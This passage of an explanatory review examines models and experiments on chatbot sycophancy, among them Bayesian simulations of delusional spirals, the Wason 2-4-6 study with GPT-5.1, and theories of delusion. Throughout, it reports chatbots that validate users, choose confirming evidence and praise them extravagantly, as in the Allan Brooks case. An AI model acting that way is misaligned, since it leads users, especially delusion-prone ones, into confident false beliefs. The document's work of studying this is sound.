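When the researchers combined the two remedies by pairing an informed user with a factual sycophant, the rate of catastrophic spirals stayed below that of naive users, but it rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upward. For informed users, the factual chatbot caused more catastrophic spirals than the inventing ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true items is harder to detect than invention, and the table supports this. An inventing chatbot that always validates backs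 a false opinion 100 percent of the time, while a factual one does so 64 percent of the time, close to the 60 percent rate at which an impartial chatbot would back a true opinion.

Another, less worrying reason is that a factual chatbot's agreement is still evidence, even if the user knows it always validates. It finds a supporting item 84 percent of the time for a true opinion and 64 percent for a false one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. For an inventing chatbot that always validates, the ratio is exactly 1, so a user who recognizes it for what it is stays at 50 percent. With the factual chatbot, the user continues to learn, usually moving toward the truth but occasionally becoming more than 99 percent confident in a false opinion. Counting only these catastrophic spirals makes the factual chatbot look worse because it leaves out the users the chatbot leads to the truth.

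### How often an ideal reasoner can be fooled

The paper's most striking figure, the rate of 0.5, is for the naive user, who is ideal only in doing the arithmetic correctly. This user starts out certain that the chatbot is impartial and cannot learn otherwise, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. An impartial chatbot would agree with a user 30 times in a row at most about once in 4.5 million attempts, yet after 30 such agreements the naive user would still be certain that the chatbot was impartial.

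The informed user is a better test of the title. If an idea is false, this user has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of it. To see why, imagine 9,900 conversations about a false idea and 9,900 about a true one, with the chatbot's π drawn each time from the range the user considers possible. The user starts each conversation undecided, and the conversation stops if the user becomes 99 percent sure of the idea. Because the user's model of the chatbot is correct, that confidence is justified, so among the stopped conversations true ideas should outnumber false ones by at least 99 to 1. At most 9,900 conversations about a true idea can stop, so on average no more than 100 of the 9,900 about a false idea can.

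This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. It applies to any quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If the quantity starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 99 is at most 1/99. The informed user's odds on a false idea are such a quantity. When the user first states the idea, the inventing chatbot agrees with probability 0.7 and disagrees with probability 0.3. Agreement multiplies the odds by 8/7, and disagreement multiplies them by 2/3. The average multiplier is therefore 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1, and it is also 1 in every later round.

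Statisticians use the inequality for a similar problem. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, apply it to companies that compare two versions of a product and check the results after every new observation. The inequality limits the rate of false alarms even if a company stops as soon as the evidence looks strong enough. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) covers tests that average over an unknown quantity, as the informed user averages over π.

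The true chance is usually below the limit. A user who correctly trusts an impartial chatbot has a 1 in 130 chance of ever passing 99 percent confidence in the falsehood, because the odds jump from 86 to 130, skipping 99. Ending the conversation after 100 rounds lowers the chance further, to about 0.7 percent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) identifies this kind of overshoot as one reason the inequality overstates the risk in a finite number of rounds.

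The bound of 1/99 applies to both informed conditions, however the chatbot selects its evidence, as long as the user understands its strategies. It is an average over the user's prior on π, so the rate at a particular π could be higher if the rates at others were lower. If a user gave only a tenth of their prior to the kind of chatbot they were actually using, the bound would be ten times weaker, about 10 percent. The naive user gives no weight to a sycophantic chatbot and so has no protection.

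The title's claim therefore holds for ideal reasoners, but the effect is small. Sycophancy raises the informed user's risk above the baseline at some settings, and the simulations included enough conversations to detect the increase. But averaged over the user's prior, the total risk cannot exceed about 1 percent, and a user who rightly trusts an impartial chatbot already has a risk of 0.7 percent. Nearly all the large effects in the paper come from users who are wrong about the chatbot. People who are warned that chatbots flatter them may still not be informed users in the model's sense, since they don't learn from the warning how the chatbot picks its replies or how to discount them.

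Chandra and colleagues anticipate the objection that the effect is small by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." This is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore a risk because it is below 1 percent. But only the excess over an impartial chatbot's rate is due to sycophancy. We can't use the model to estimate how many real users that excess represents, because its rates depend on the numbers the researchers chose.

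Even a perfect reasoner is in much greater danger when the false idea already seems likely before the conversation begins. For a user who does not start at even odds, the chance of being argued into near-certainty is at most their prior odds on the falsehood divided by 99. A well-informed reasoner might give odds of one in a million to an extraordinary idea, such as a new mathematics that breaks the world's encryption. Their chance of being argued into near-certainty is then at most 1 in 99 million. If the same reasoner starts out 80 percent sure of a false idea, the bound is about 4 percent.

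### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists had already shown that people can be persuaded even when they understand the persuader's strategy. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (which witnesses to call, which tests to order) but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

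With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge works out that an implicated defendant has an even chance of being guilty, and so convicts. The conviction rate is 60 percent, although the judge makes no mistake in reasoning and knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

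The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief. In 60 cases the judge ends at 50 percent and in 40 cases at zero, which averages to the original 30 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the persuader. The prosecutor gains by spreading out the judge's beliefs so that more of them just reach the level needed to convict.

Like the prosecutor, a factual sycophant chooses which true evidence to present. But the prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the chatbot supports whatever the user has just said. The informed user also has a harder task than the judge, because they have to estimate the chatbot's strategy from its replies.

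The same formula gives the limit in both cases. The largest share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor can get convicted is the prior odds of guilt divided by the odds the judge requires. In the example, these are 3 to 7 and 1 to 1, so the share is three in seven. If the judge required 99 percent certainty, the prosecutor could get at most 1 in 231 innocent defendants convicted. If the prior odds were also even, the limit would be 1 in 99, the same as for the informed user.

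Someone who understands the strategy is therefore much easier to persuade when they will act on a moderate belief than when they need to be nearly certain. A sycophantic chatbot might often push an informed user into a decision they were already close to making, such as sending an angry message. The parallel gives less reason to expect the chatbot to produce the near-certainty of a delusion.

### Later work on the model

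Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the simulations with 50 rounds instead of 100. Naive users became 99 percent sure of the falsehood in 44.5 percent of conversations at π = 0.8 and 50.6 percent at π = 1. For informed users, the rate stayed below 0.2 percent at every setting, lower than in the original. Informed users change their minds slowly, so halving the conversation gives them less time to become that sure of the falsehood.

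Konigsberg then had each user talk for ten rounds with a third person who assumed the user was an ordinary honest informant. The third person's average belief in the truth was about 11 percentage points lower when the user's chatbot had always validated them than when it had been impartial. The gap was still nearly 10 points with informed users. Konigsberg concludes that people who guard against flattery protect themselves but not those they talk to.

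But the gap means something different for informed and naive users. An inventing chatbot that always validates gives no information about the truth, so informed users are left roughly undecided and have nothing to pass on. The third person then misses what they would have learned from someone better informed. Naive users pass on confident beliefs, about half of which are false.

In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) replace the rounds of conversation with a continuous equation for the log of the user's odds. The user's belief tends to return to its ordinary level, while feedback pushes it further in the direction it already leans. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. When the user has no initial bias, the belief settles back to neutral if *a* is below a critical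 value. Above that value, it moves to one of two extremes and stays there unless strong outside evidence dislodges it.

This resembles the tipping point for naive users in the original model, but the assumptions differ. Ghosh and colleagues' user is drawn in partly because they enjoy praise, which plays no part in Bayes' rule. Ghosh and colleagues also define an informed user as one whose liking for flattery is close to zero, so the feedback disappears by assumption. Chandra and colleagues' informed user has to work out how much to discount each reply and can get it wrong. To help such a user, Ghosh and colleagues also recommend the test of leaning towards opposite views in separate conversations.

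*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with real people that found the opposite of the effect many researchers feared. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking with an ordinary one, or after talking with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

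The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Talking with it still brought the choices of people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the choices to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together less, but it did not push them further apart than they were with no chatbot.

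Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the benefit to useful information in the replies, including considerations that participants had overlooked. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model reports only one item per round, so it cannot give an argument and a counterargument in the same reply. Their model does fit the finding that added sycophancy weakened the benefit. It also partly fits the benefit itself, since most of the model's users learn the truth when the chatbot is factual or only occasionally sycophantic.

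The experiment is a much weaker test of catastrophic spirals because it measured average changes in ordinary decisions after a conversation about each one. The model predicts that a minority of users will become certain of something false over many rounds, and an average can improve while a few people get much worse. To look for those few, an experiment would have to follow people through long conversations about a single belief, recording how sure they were at the start and after each reply.

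## Examples chosen to fit the user's own guess

A chatbot can strengthen a belief by supplying examples, even if it gives no opinion on the belief. Someone who suspects that coworkers are dropping hints about them might ask what such hints would look like, and the chatbot will produce several. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University model this kind of sycophancy in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their model, the chatbot picks examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the real world. This can mislead even a user who has no liking for flattery and no bias toward confirming evidence.

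### Why the average belief does not move

The user starts with some data, *d*₀, and several hypotheses that might explain it. Their belief in a hypothesis *h* is written p(*h* | *d*₀). They tell the chatbot one guess, *h*\*, chosen at random in proportion to belief, so someone who gives an idea a 20 percent chance voices it 20 percent of the time. An honest chatbot ignores the guess and draws its next example, *d*₁, from the real process. The sycophantic chatbot draws it from p(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if the guess were true. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as usual:

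new belief in *h* = p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀) / p(*d*₁ | *d*₀)

The denominator is how likely the user thought the example *d*₁ was. It is the probability of *d*₁ under each hypothesis, multiplied by the user's belief in that hypothesis and summed over all the hypotheses.

The average new belief weights each possible result by how often the chatbot produces the example that leads to it. The chatbot uses whichever hypothesis the user voices, and the user voices each one in proportion to their belief in it, so an example's frequency equals the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel, leaving p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀) for each example. Under any one hypothesis, the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1, so summing over the examples gives p(*h* | *d*₀), the belief the user started with.

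In the vaccine example, an item of evidence points toward danger 60 percent of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40 percent of the time if they are safe. If 1,000 users are each 20 percent sure of danger, about 200 of them say "dangerous", and the chatbot gives them items typical of a world where vaccines are dangerous. Their belief in danger rises to 22.1 percent on average. The other 800 say "safe" and get items typical of a safe world, so their belief in danger falls to 19.5 percent on average. The average across all users is still 20 percent.

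The users have learned nothing as a group, but each has tended to move toward their own guess, and over many rounds this makes them certain. With an honest chatbot, a hypothesis gains or loses support according to how well it predicts the real examples, and after enough examples the user settles on the hypothesis that predicts them best. Batista and Griffiths point out that the same reasoning applies when the examples come from *h*\*. Since *h*\* itself then predicts them best, a user who keeps voicing it becomes convinced of it.

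### Starting belief sets the risk

The average belief never changes, and each user ends up certain of one hypothesis, so the chance that a user ends up convinced of a given hypothesis equals the probability they gave it at the start. This holds whether the user sticks to one guess or picks a new one each round according to their current beliefs, because each sequence of examples has the same probability in both cases.

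The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a general version of this in 1949. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, illustrate it with a simulation that starts with ten observations of an unknown quantity, then generates 1,000 more from the model's own predictions, updating the model after each one as if it were real. Each run settles on a nearly exact value, but the values vary between runs as widely as the uncertainty that remained after the first ten observations. Doob's theorem requires that the hypotheses predict different data, since otherwise no amount of data could tell them apart.

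In this model, a user's chance of ending up convinced of a false idea equals the probability they gave it at the start, whether that was 10 percent or one in a million. With honest evidence, someone who starts out 20 percent sure of a false idea has at most a 1 in 396 chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of it, by the bound in the previous section. With the sycophantic chatbot, the chance is about one in five.

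A delusion-prone person who initially finds an extraordinary idea more plausible than others do therefore has a proportionally higher risk of coming to believe it, even if they reason as well as anyone else. But the model doesn't explain why someone who finds an idea absurd would often come to believe it.

### Supporting a guess and validating an opinion

When set to always validate, the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model reports an item that supports whatever opinion the user has just voiced. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot supports that opinion only as often as the evidence would if the opinion were true, which is 60 percent of the time in the vaccine example.

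Suppose a user who is 20 percent sure of danger talks to the chatbot that always validates. Each item multiplies or divides their odds of danger by 1.5. One time in five, the user says "dangerous" and their belief in danger rises to 27.3 percent. The other four times, they say "safe" and it falls to 14.3 percent. Their belief in danger after one round averages 16.9 percent, so validation has, on average, pushed this user further toward the view they already favored.

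The table compares the two chatbots. The last two columns give the chance that the user eventually becomes certain of danger in an unlimited conversation, assuming the user takes every reply as honest.

| Belief in danger at the start | Average after one round, examples fit the guess | Average after one round, always validates | Ends certain, examples fit the guess | Ends certain, always validates |
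|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 7.6% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 20% | 16.9% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 38.5% | 40% | 26% |
| 60% | 60% | 61.5% | 60% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 83.1% | 80% | 98.7% |

The chatbot that always validates is much the safer of the two for someone who doubts a false idea, because it mostly validates the doubt, but it is more dangerous for someone who already leans toward the idea. A higher starting belief raises the risk with either chatbot, but with the validating one the risk rises steeply when the starting belief is around 50 percent.

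These figures assume that people voice an idea only as often as they believe it. A frightened or preoccupied person may voice it more often, for example by asking a chatbot every night whether the neighbors are spying on her, even if she usually thinks it unlikely. Suppose a user who is 20 percent sure of danger says "dangerous" half the time. Either chatbot then raises her belief to 20.8 percent on average after one round. If she says it every time, the average is 22.1 percent with the chatbot that fits examples to her guess and 27.3 percent with the one that always validates. If she keeps saying it every round, the validating chatbot makes her 99 percent sure in 15 rounds, and the other takes about 75 on average.

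When examples are chosen to fit her guess, her belief rises on average whenever she says "dangerous" at a rate higher than the probability she gives it. With the validating chatbot, it rises on average only if she says "dangerous" more than about 44 percent of the time. A person's preoccupation with an idea could therefore matter as much as their initial belief in it. In *Dimensions of Delusions and Attribution Biases along the Continuum of Psychosis*, Tang and Leung (2015) found that 70 patients with a first episode of psychosis were more preoccupied with their unusual beliefs than healthy people were. But the patients also scored higher on conviction, so this does not show that they would voice the beliefs more often than their level of conviction would predict.

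### The 2-4-6 task

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed triples such as 8-10-12, which did fit. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so people could never learn from these triples that their guess was too narrow.

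Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Failing to Falsify* that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. For every triple that fitted their own guess, these 6 had proposed 1.79 that broke it, while the others had proposed only 0.24. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* reports that about one person in five also succeeded at the first attempt in later studies.

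Wason took this as a bias toward confirmation, but Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that people were using a "positive test strategy", a generally sensible habit of checking cases where they expect to find what they are looking for. If you have a theory about which people get a rare disease, you will find its mistakes faster by examining people who are at risk according to the theory than by searching for patients among everyone else. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every triple that fits the usual guess also fits the true rule.

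Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even". Klayman and Ha had already used this rule as an example of a rule that positive tests can sometimes expose. A person who guesses "numbers going up by two" might try 1-3-5, which fits the guess, and learn that it breaks the rule. In the new experiment, however, the chatbot supplied all the triples, so a participant could not make this discovery unless the chatbot supplied a revealing one.

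### What happened when a chatbot chose the examples

In the experiment, 557 people recruited online talked with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In each round they saw a triple, stated their guess about the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that guess was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot, four of which appear in the table. Confidence change is the average rating in the third round minus the average in the first.

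| Chatbot | Triples it offered | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instructions on which triples to offer | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but not told which triples to offer. Of its users, 11.8 percent found the rule, twice the share of the default chatbot's users. The numbers are too small to conclude that praise helped, but it did not obviously make users less likely to find the rule.

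The results were much clearer for confidence than for discovery. Confidence rose significantly more with the confirming chatbot than with the disconfirming one. The difference was also significant among participants who failed to find the rule, whose confidence rose 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. The default chatbot also differed significantly from the disconfirming one, and its 5.4-point rise in confidence was significantly above zero.

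Discovery rates differed significantly across the five groups, but the central comparison, between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, was not significant (*p* = 0.14). The default chatbot's users found the rule significantly less often than the disconfirming chatbot's users, though only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). The difference between the default and random chatbots was large and highly significant for both discovery and confidence, but the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

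Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves like one instructed to confirm. The two did not differ significantly on either measure, and the researchers also tested whether the results were close enough to count as equivalent. For discovery, they counted gaps of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is generous when the default rate is only 5.9 percent, and it is wider than the 8.2-point gap they treat as a real difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots.

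The model explains why a few examples could change confidence so much. Suppose the triples use whole numbers from 1 to 20. There are 1,000 possible triples of even numbers, but only 8 of them go up by two. If 8-10-12 were a random draw from the rule, it would be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. A user who thinks the chatbot draws at random is therefore right to become much more confident in the narrow rule. An even triple actually drawn at random would break that rule 992 times in 1,000.

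Although their confidence fell, about 70 percent of the people who saw random triples still failed to find the rule. Many had apparently learned that their guess was wrong without working out what was right, which is still better than being confidently mistaken. The scoring may understate progress, because a participant who moved from "going up by two" to "increasing even numbers" was closer to the answer but still counted as wrong.

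More participants dropped out with the random chatbot: 16.1 percent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent with the confirming chatbot. People may have quit because the random triples frustrated them, and those who stayed may have been better at the puzzle. But dropout is unlikely to explain the whole gap in discovery. If 16.1 percent of the random group were also missing from the discovery count, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5 percent to about 25 percent, still four times the rate with the default chatbot.

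The experiment tests only part of the theory. Participants saw just two new triples, so it could not show whether people eventually become certain, or whether they do so in proportion to their starting beliefs. The stakes were also low. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the puzzle for $1.10 and probably cared little about the rule beforehand. Batista and Griffiths note that a deep-seated belief might be harder to shift, or the effect might be stronger on sensitive subjects, where developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense.

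It is also uncertain why the default chatbot offered unhelpful examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or that training on human ratings has taught it to agree. Language models also tend to test examples that fit their own guesses when they have to find the rule themselves. Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models puzzles like Wason's and found that models that proposed more triples that did not fit their guesses succeeded more often. Prompts designed to help people avoid confirmation bias, such as an instruction to try a triple with an opposite property, raised the models' average success rate from 42 to 56 percent.

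### Testing ideas among people prone to delusion

Batista and Griffiths did not select participants for proneness to delusion, and earlier research gives mixed evidence on whether people prone to delusion test ideas differently. In *Specificity of the 'jump-to-conclusions' bias in deluded patients*, Peters, Thornton and colleagues (2008) gave Wason's task to 37 patients with psychosis. *The Role of Cognitive Biases in the Development, Maintenance and Treatment of Delusional Belief* (Balzan, 2012) reports that those with delusions did no worse than those without. In *Sensible Hypothesis Testing in Deluded, Depressed and Normal Subjects*, Bentall and Young (1996) asked patients with persecutory delusions how they would prove which of three factors had caused an everyday event. These patients chose much the same tests as depressed patients and healthy people.

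Balzan thought both tasks were poorly suited to detecting a real confirmation bias and instead adapted a children's task that Samuels and McDonald published in 2002. Participants learned the features of three kinds of alien, then had to choose the best question for finding out whether a particular one was hiding behind a curtain. In the harder version, the best question asked about a feature that this alien lacked and the other two had. The alternatives asked about features it shared with one of the others, so a yes could not show which of the two was there. Over three trials, 25 patients with schizophrenia chose the best question 1.60 times on average, compared with 2.76 times for 25 people with low scores on the Peters Delusions Inventory.

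In the published version, *Confirmation biases across the psychosis continuum* (2013), Balzan, Delfabbro and colleagues also attribute this bias to delusion-prone people without a diagnosis. But the 25 people in that group averaged 2.08, which was not significantly different from the low scorers' average. The patients also had poorer working memory than the low scorers, which could have made the harder questions more difficult for them. If delusion-prone people do prefer questions that invite a yes, that habit would make it harder for them to discover mistakes on their own. But asking better questions would not protect them from the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's model, because it answers every question as if their guess were true.

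## Delusion as a misweighting of belief and evidence

In the models of sycophancy, the fault lies mainly in the chatbot, while in theories of delusion it lies in the person. Many of these theories treat a delusion as a conclusion drawn from evidence, but they differ on whether the evidence is abnormal or the person weighs it wrongly against prior beliefs. The effect of a chatbot's agreement would depend on which of these is right.

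### A strange experience and a failure to revise

In Capgras delusion, a person believes that a look-alike stranger has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. Familiar faces normally trigger a response in the autonomic nervous system, which researchers can detect as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) cites four studies in which patients responded no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Damage has apparently cut the link between recognizing a face and responding to it, so a man recognizes his wife's features but his body responds as it would to a stranger.

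In 1974 the psychologist Brendan Maher argued that delusions are normal explanations of abnormal experiences. Coltheart and colleagues express this idea with Bayes' rule. Suppose a man sees his wife but doesn't have his usual response to her, and that he initially gives a probability of 1 in 100 to the idea that she is a stranger. The probability of the missing response is 999 in 1,000 if she is a stranger and 1 in 1,000 if she is his wife, so it is 999 times as likely if she is a stranger. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 999 gives odds of about 10 to 1 that she is a stranger, or a probability of 91 percent. His inference is correct given those starting figures. Coltheart and colleagues think this inference is unconscious, and that the first thing he notices is the belief that this is not his wife.

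But the missing response cannot be the whole cause. Some people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also lack it but still recognize their families. Coltheart and colleagues found the same pattern in six other delusions. For example, many people have a paralyzed left arm after a stroke, but only some believe it belongs to someone else.

Two-factor theory therefore adds a second fault. The odd experience supplies the idea, and an impaired ability to revise beliefs lets it persist. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that both groups of patients first conclude that the woman is a stranger. Relatives then insist that she is the wife, and she wears a ring engraved with the wife's initials. The patients with ventromedial damage accept this evidence, while those with Capgras delusion disregard it. Coltheart and colleagues acknowledge that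 they know of no study showing that patients with ventromedial damage ever hold the belief, even briefly.

They link the second fault to damage in the right frontal lobe and think the ability to revise beliefs is weakened but not destroyed. One woman believed that her paralyzed left arm was her mother's. When researchers ran ice water into her left ear, which activates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged the arm as her own. Two hours later the delusion had returned.

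Suppose, as in one of Coltheart and colleagues' illustrations, that the evidence from the relatives and the ring has a probability of 90 percent if the woman is the wife and 1 percent if she is a stranger. A husband who can revise his beliefs goes from 91 percent sure that she is a stranger to 10 percent. If a chatbot then agrees with his original suspicion, and he treats it as the strict adviser described earlier, whose yes multiplies the odds by 9, he returns to about 50 percent. A husband who disregards the relatives stays at 91 percent, and the chatbot's agreement raises him to 99 percent. He can accept the agreement because, on this theory, the fault makes him reject only evidence that the stranger idea cannot explain. Agreement has a larger effect in percentage points on the husband who can revise, because it reverses much of the effect of his relatives' evidence.

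The theory also explains why some delusions come and go. Relatives and doctors argue against the belief until the patient gives it up, and then they stop. The patient's response to the wife's face is still missing, so the belief returns. In *more on explaining delusions by max* (2014), a blog discussion, Coltheart adds that tactful conversation can sometimes bring temporary doubts. A chatbot that agreed with the patient between these conversations could shorten the periods of doubt.

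Chatbot users rarely have a known brain injury like this, and a chatbot cannot confirm a skin response that the user does not notice. But Coltheart and colleagues accept that delusions of persecution, and delusions that ordinary events carry personal messages, may begin with conscious experiences. Maher's patients described light that seemed abnormally bright and a recurrent crackling sound in a wall. A user can describe such experiences to a chatbot and ask what they mean.

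Allan Brooks fits the theory only partly. The published accounts describe no strange experience that set off his belief, unless ChatGPT's extraordinary praise counts as one. He also gave up the belief in an afternoon after Gemini contradicted it, so his ability to revise his beliefs cannot have been badly impaired by then.

### Discounting what one already believed

McKay (2012) objects in *Delusional Inference* that the husband's starting figure of 1 in 100 is far too high. At that rate, a husband who saw his wife once a day would expect to meet an impostor more than three times a year. McKay lowers the figure to 0.00027, or about one impostor every ten years, which he still considers unusually high. With the other numbers unchanged, the missing response then makes the husband only 21 percent sure that she is a stranger, so he should go on believing that she is his wife.

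The order of events is also a problem. If the husband had already lost the ability to revise his beliefs, the missing response could not have led him to believe that his wife was a stranger. He would have to lose that ability after adopting the belief but before his relatives could talk him out of it.

McKay proposes instead that patients give too little weight to their priors and too much to whatever best explains the experience. He represents this by moving each prior toward an equal share among the hypotheses the person is considering:

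adjusted prior = prior − *x* × (prior − 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of hypotheses and *x* is the strength of the bias. When *x* is 0, the person follows Bayes' rule, and the closer *x* gets to 1, the more they ignore what they believed before. With two hypotheses and *x* set at 0.02, the husband's prior rises from 0.027 percent to about 1.03 percent, close to the figure that Coltheart and colleagues assumed, so he again ends up 91 percent sure that his wife is a stranger. The patients with ventromedial damage do not have the bias, so they never adopt the belief.

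The bias has its largest proportional effect on the least probable ideas. If someone gives an idea odds of one in a million and three strict advisers independently endorse it, the endorsements together multiply the odds by 729, which leaves an unbiased person less than 0.1 percent sure. McKay models a single update, but if the same small bias applies before each endorsement, a biased person's confidence rises to 8 percent, then 48, then 89. The same would happen to a user who mistook a chatbot for a strict adviser and its repeated praise for independent judgments.

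But the adjustment also weakens beliefs that are already firm. If two people are each 99.9 percent sure of an idea and a strict adviser rejects it, the unbiased person's confidence falls to 99.1 percent and the biased person's to 91 percent. By itself, then, the bias makes an extraordinary belief easier to acquire and to lose, whereas delusions usually persist. In Capgras delusion, the belief can last because the husband has the same strange experience every time he sees his wife. A belief that rested on a chatbot's agreement would last only if the chatbot kept agreeing. Brooks's repeated requests for reassurance are at least compatible with this.

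McKay chose the value of *x* to show that a small bias is enough; he did not measure it in patients. He suggests that the bias could come from excess prediction error, the central quantity in predictive processing.

### Prediction error and precision

In predictive processing, the brain corrects its predictions using prediction error, the mismatch between the input it expected and the input it received. The predictions form a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the one below, and errors pass upward when a prediction fails. Lower levels deal with simple, fast-changing features such as edges and sounds, and higher levels with slower, more abstract matters such as other people's intentions. *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* (2019) describes perception and belief as faster and slower phases of this single process, so that what we believe also affects what we see.

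How far an error changes a belief depends on precision, the reliability that the brain assigns to the belief and to the new signal. For a quantity that the brain estimates on a scale, the rule is

new belief = old belief + [evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

Suppose a woman estimates how much her neighbors watch her, from 0 (never) to 100 (constantly). Her estimate is 10. A curtain moves as she walks past, which on its own would suggest 70, so the prediction error is 60. If her prior has a precision of 4 and the evidence a precision of 1, her estimate rises by one fifth of the error, or 12, to 22. If the precisions are swapped, the same prior estimate and the same evidence raise it by four fifths of the error, or 48, to 58.

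*Delusional Predictions and Explanations* (Parrott, 2019) explains that the brain cannot directly know how reliable its signals are. It has to estimate this reliability, or precision, from experience, and it can get this wrong. Parrott discusses a proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark in which the brain treats prediction errors as much more reliable than they are. Ordinary events then seem to show that its whole picture of the world is mistaken, and that only a radical new belief can explain them.

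In a related theory, the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed in 2003 that disordered dopamine signaling in psychosis makes unimportant things feel important, which he called aberrant salience. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps mark events as worth learning from. On this account, the woman feels that the moving curtain is significant before she has any idea what it means. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the delusion in such theories as the person's way of explaining why these things feel important.

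In 2009 Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith extended the predictive account to hallucinations. They proposed that hallucinations and delusions could both arise from the same disturbance in how prediction errors change perceptions and beliefs. McKay describes some evidence for this from a brain-imaging study by Philip Corlett and colleagues. Participants learned which foods caused allergic reactions, then saw outcomes that confirmed or violated what they had learned. In healthy people, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded more to violations than to confirmations. In patients with delusions, its responses to the two did not differ significantly, and the difference was smaller in patients with more severe delusions. Parrott adds that ketamine, which can produce psychosis-like symptoms, disturbs some of the chemical systems thought to set precision.

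Predictive-processing theorists often say that this one disturbance is enough to cause a delusion. Defenders of two-factor theory object, in *a reply to phil on explaining delusions* (2014), that in Capgras delusion the prediction error is correct, because the husband's body has failed to respond as expected. They argue that the system that detects errors must be working, or he would not have looked for an explanation. Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016), in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis*, think the two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they describe delusions at different levels. McKay combines the two theories by suggesting that the missing response generates the error and a second fault amplifies it.

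### Weak priors or strong ones

Delusions resist evidence, yet if people with psychosis give too much weight to new evidence, they should change their minds too readily. Researchers disagree about how to resolve this, and some describe the basic fault in opposite ways. On the standard view, as Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, sensory evidence gets too much precision relative to priors. According to *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026), people with schizophrenia may put too much weight on priors and too little on the senses.

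The weak-prior view is most convincing for the period before a delusion forms. Many patients recall a time when everything seemed altered and full of hidden meaning, which psychiatrists call delusional mood. Harding and colleagues explain that if priors lose precision, the person stops trusting their existing picture of the world, and coincidences seem to need explaining.

The strong-prior view fits what often happens once a delusion has formed. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggests that some people expect the evidence of their senses to be noisier than it is, so they discount it and their beliefs gradually stop matching the world. Parrott illustrates this with a patient's account of waiting nervously in an apartment for a visit from the President of the United States. After a few days without a visit, the patient concluded that the President had changed his mind.

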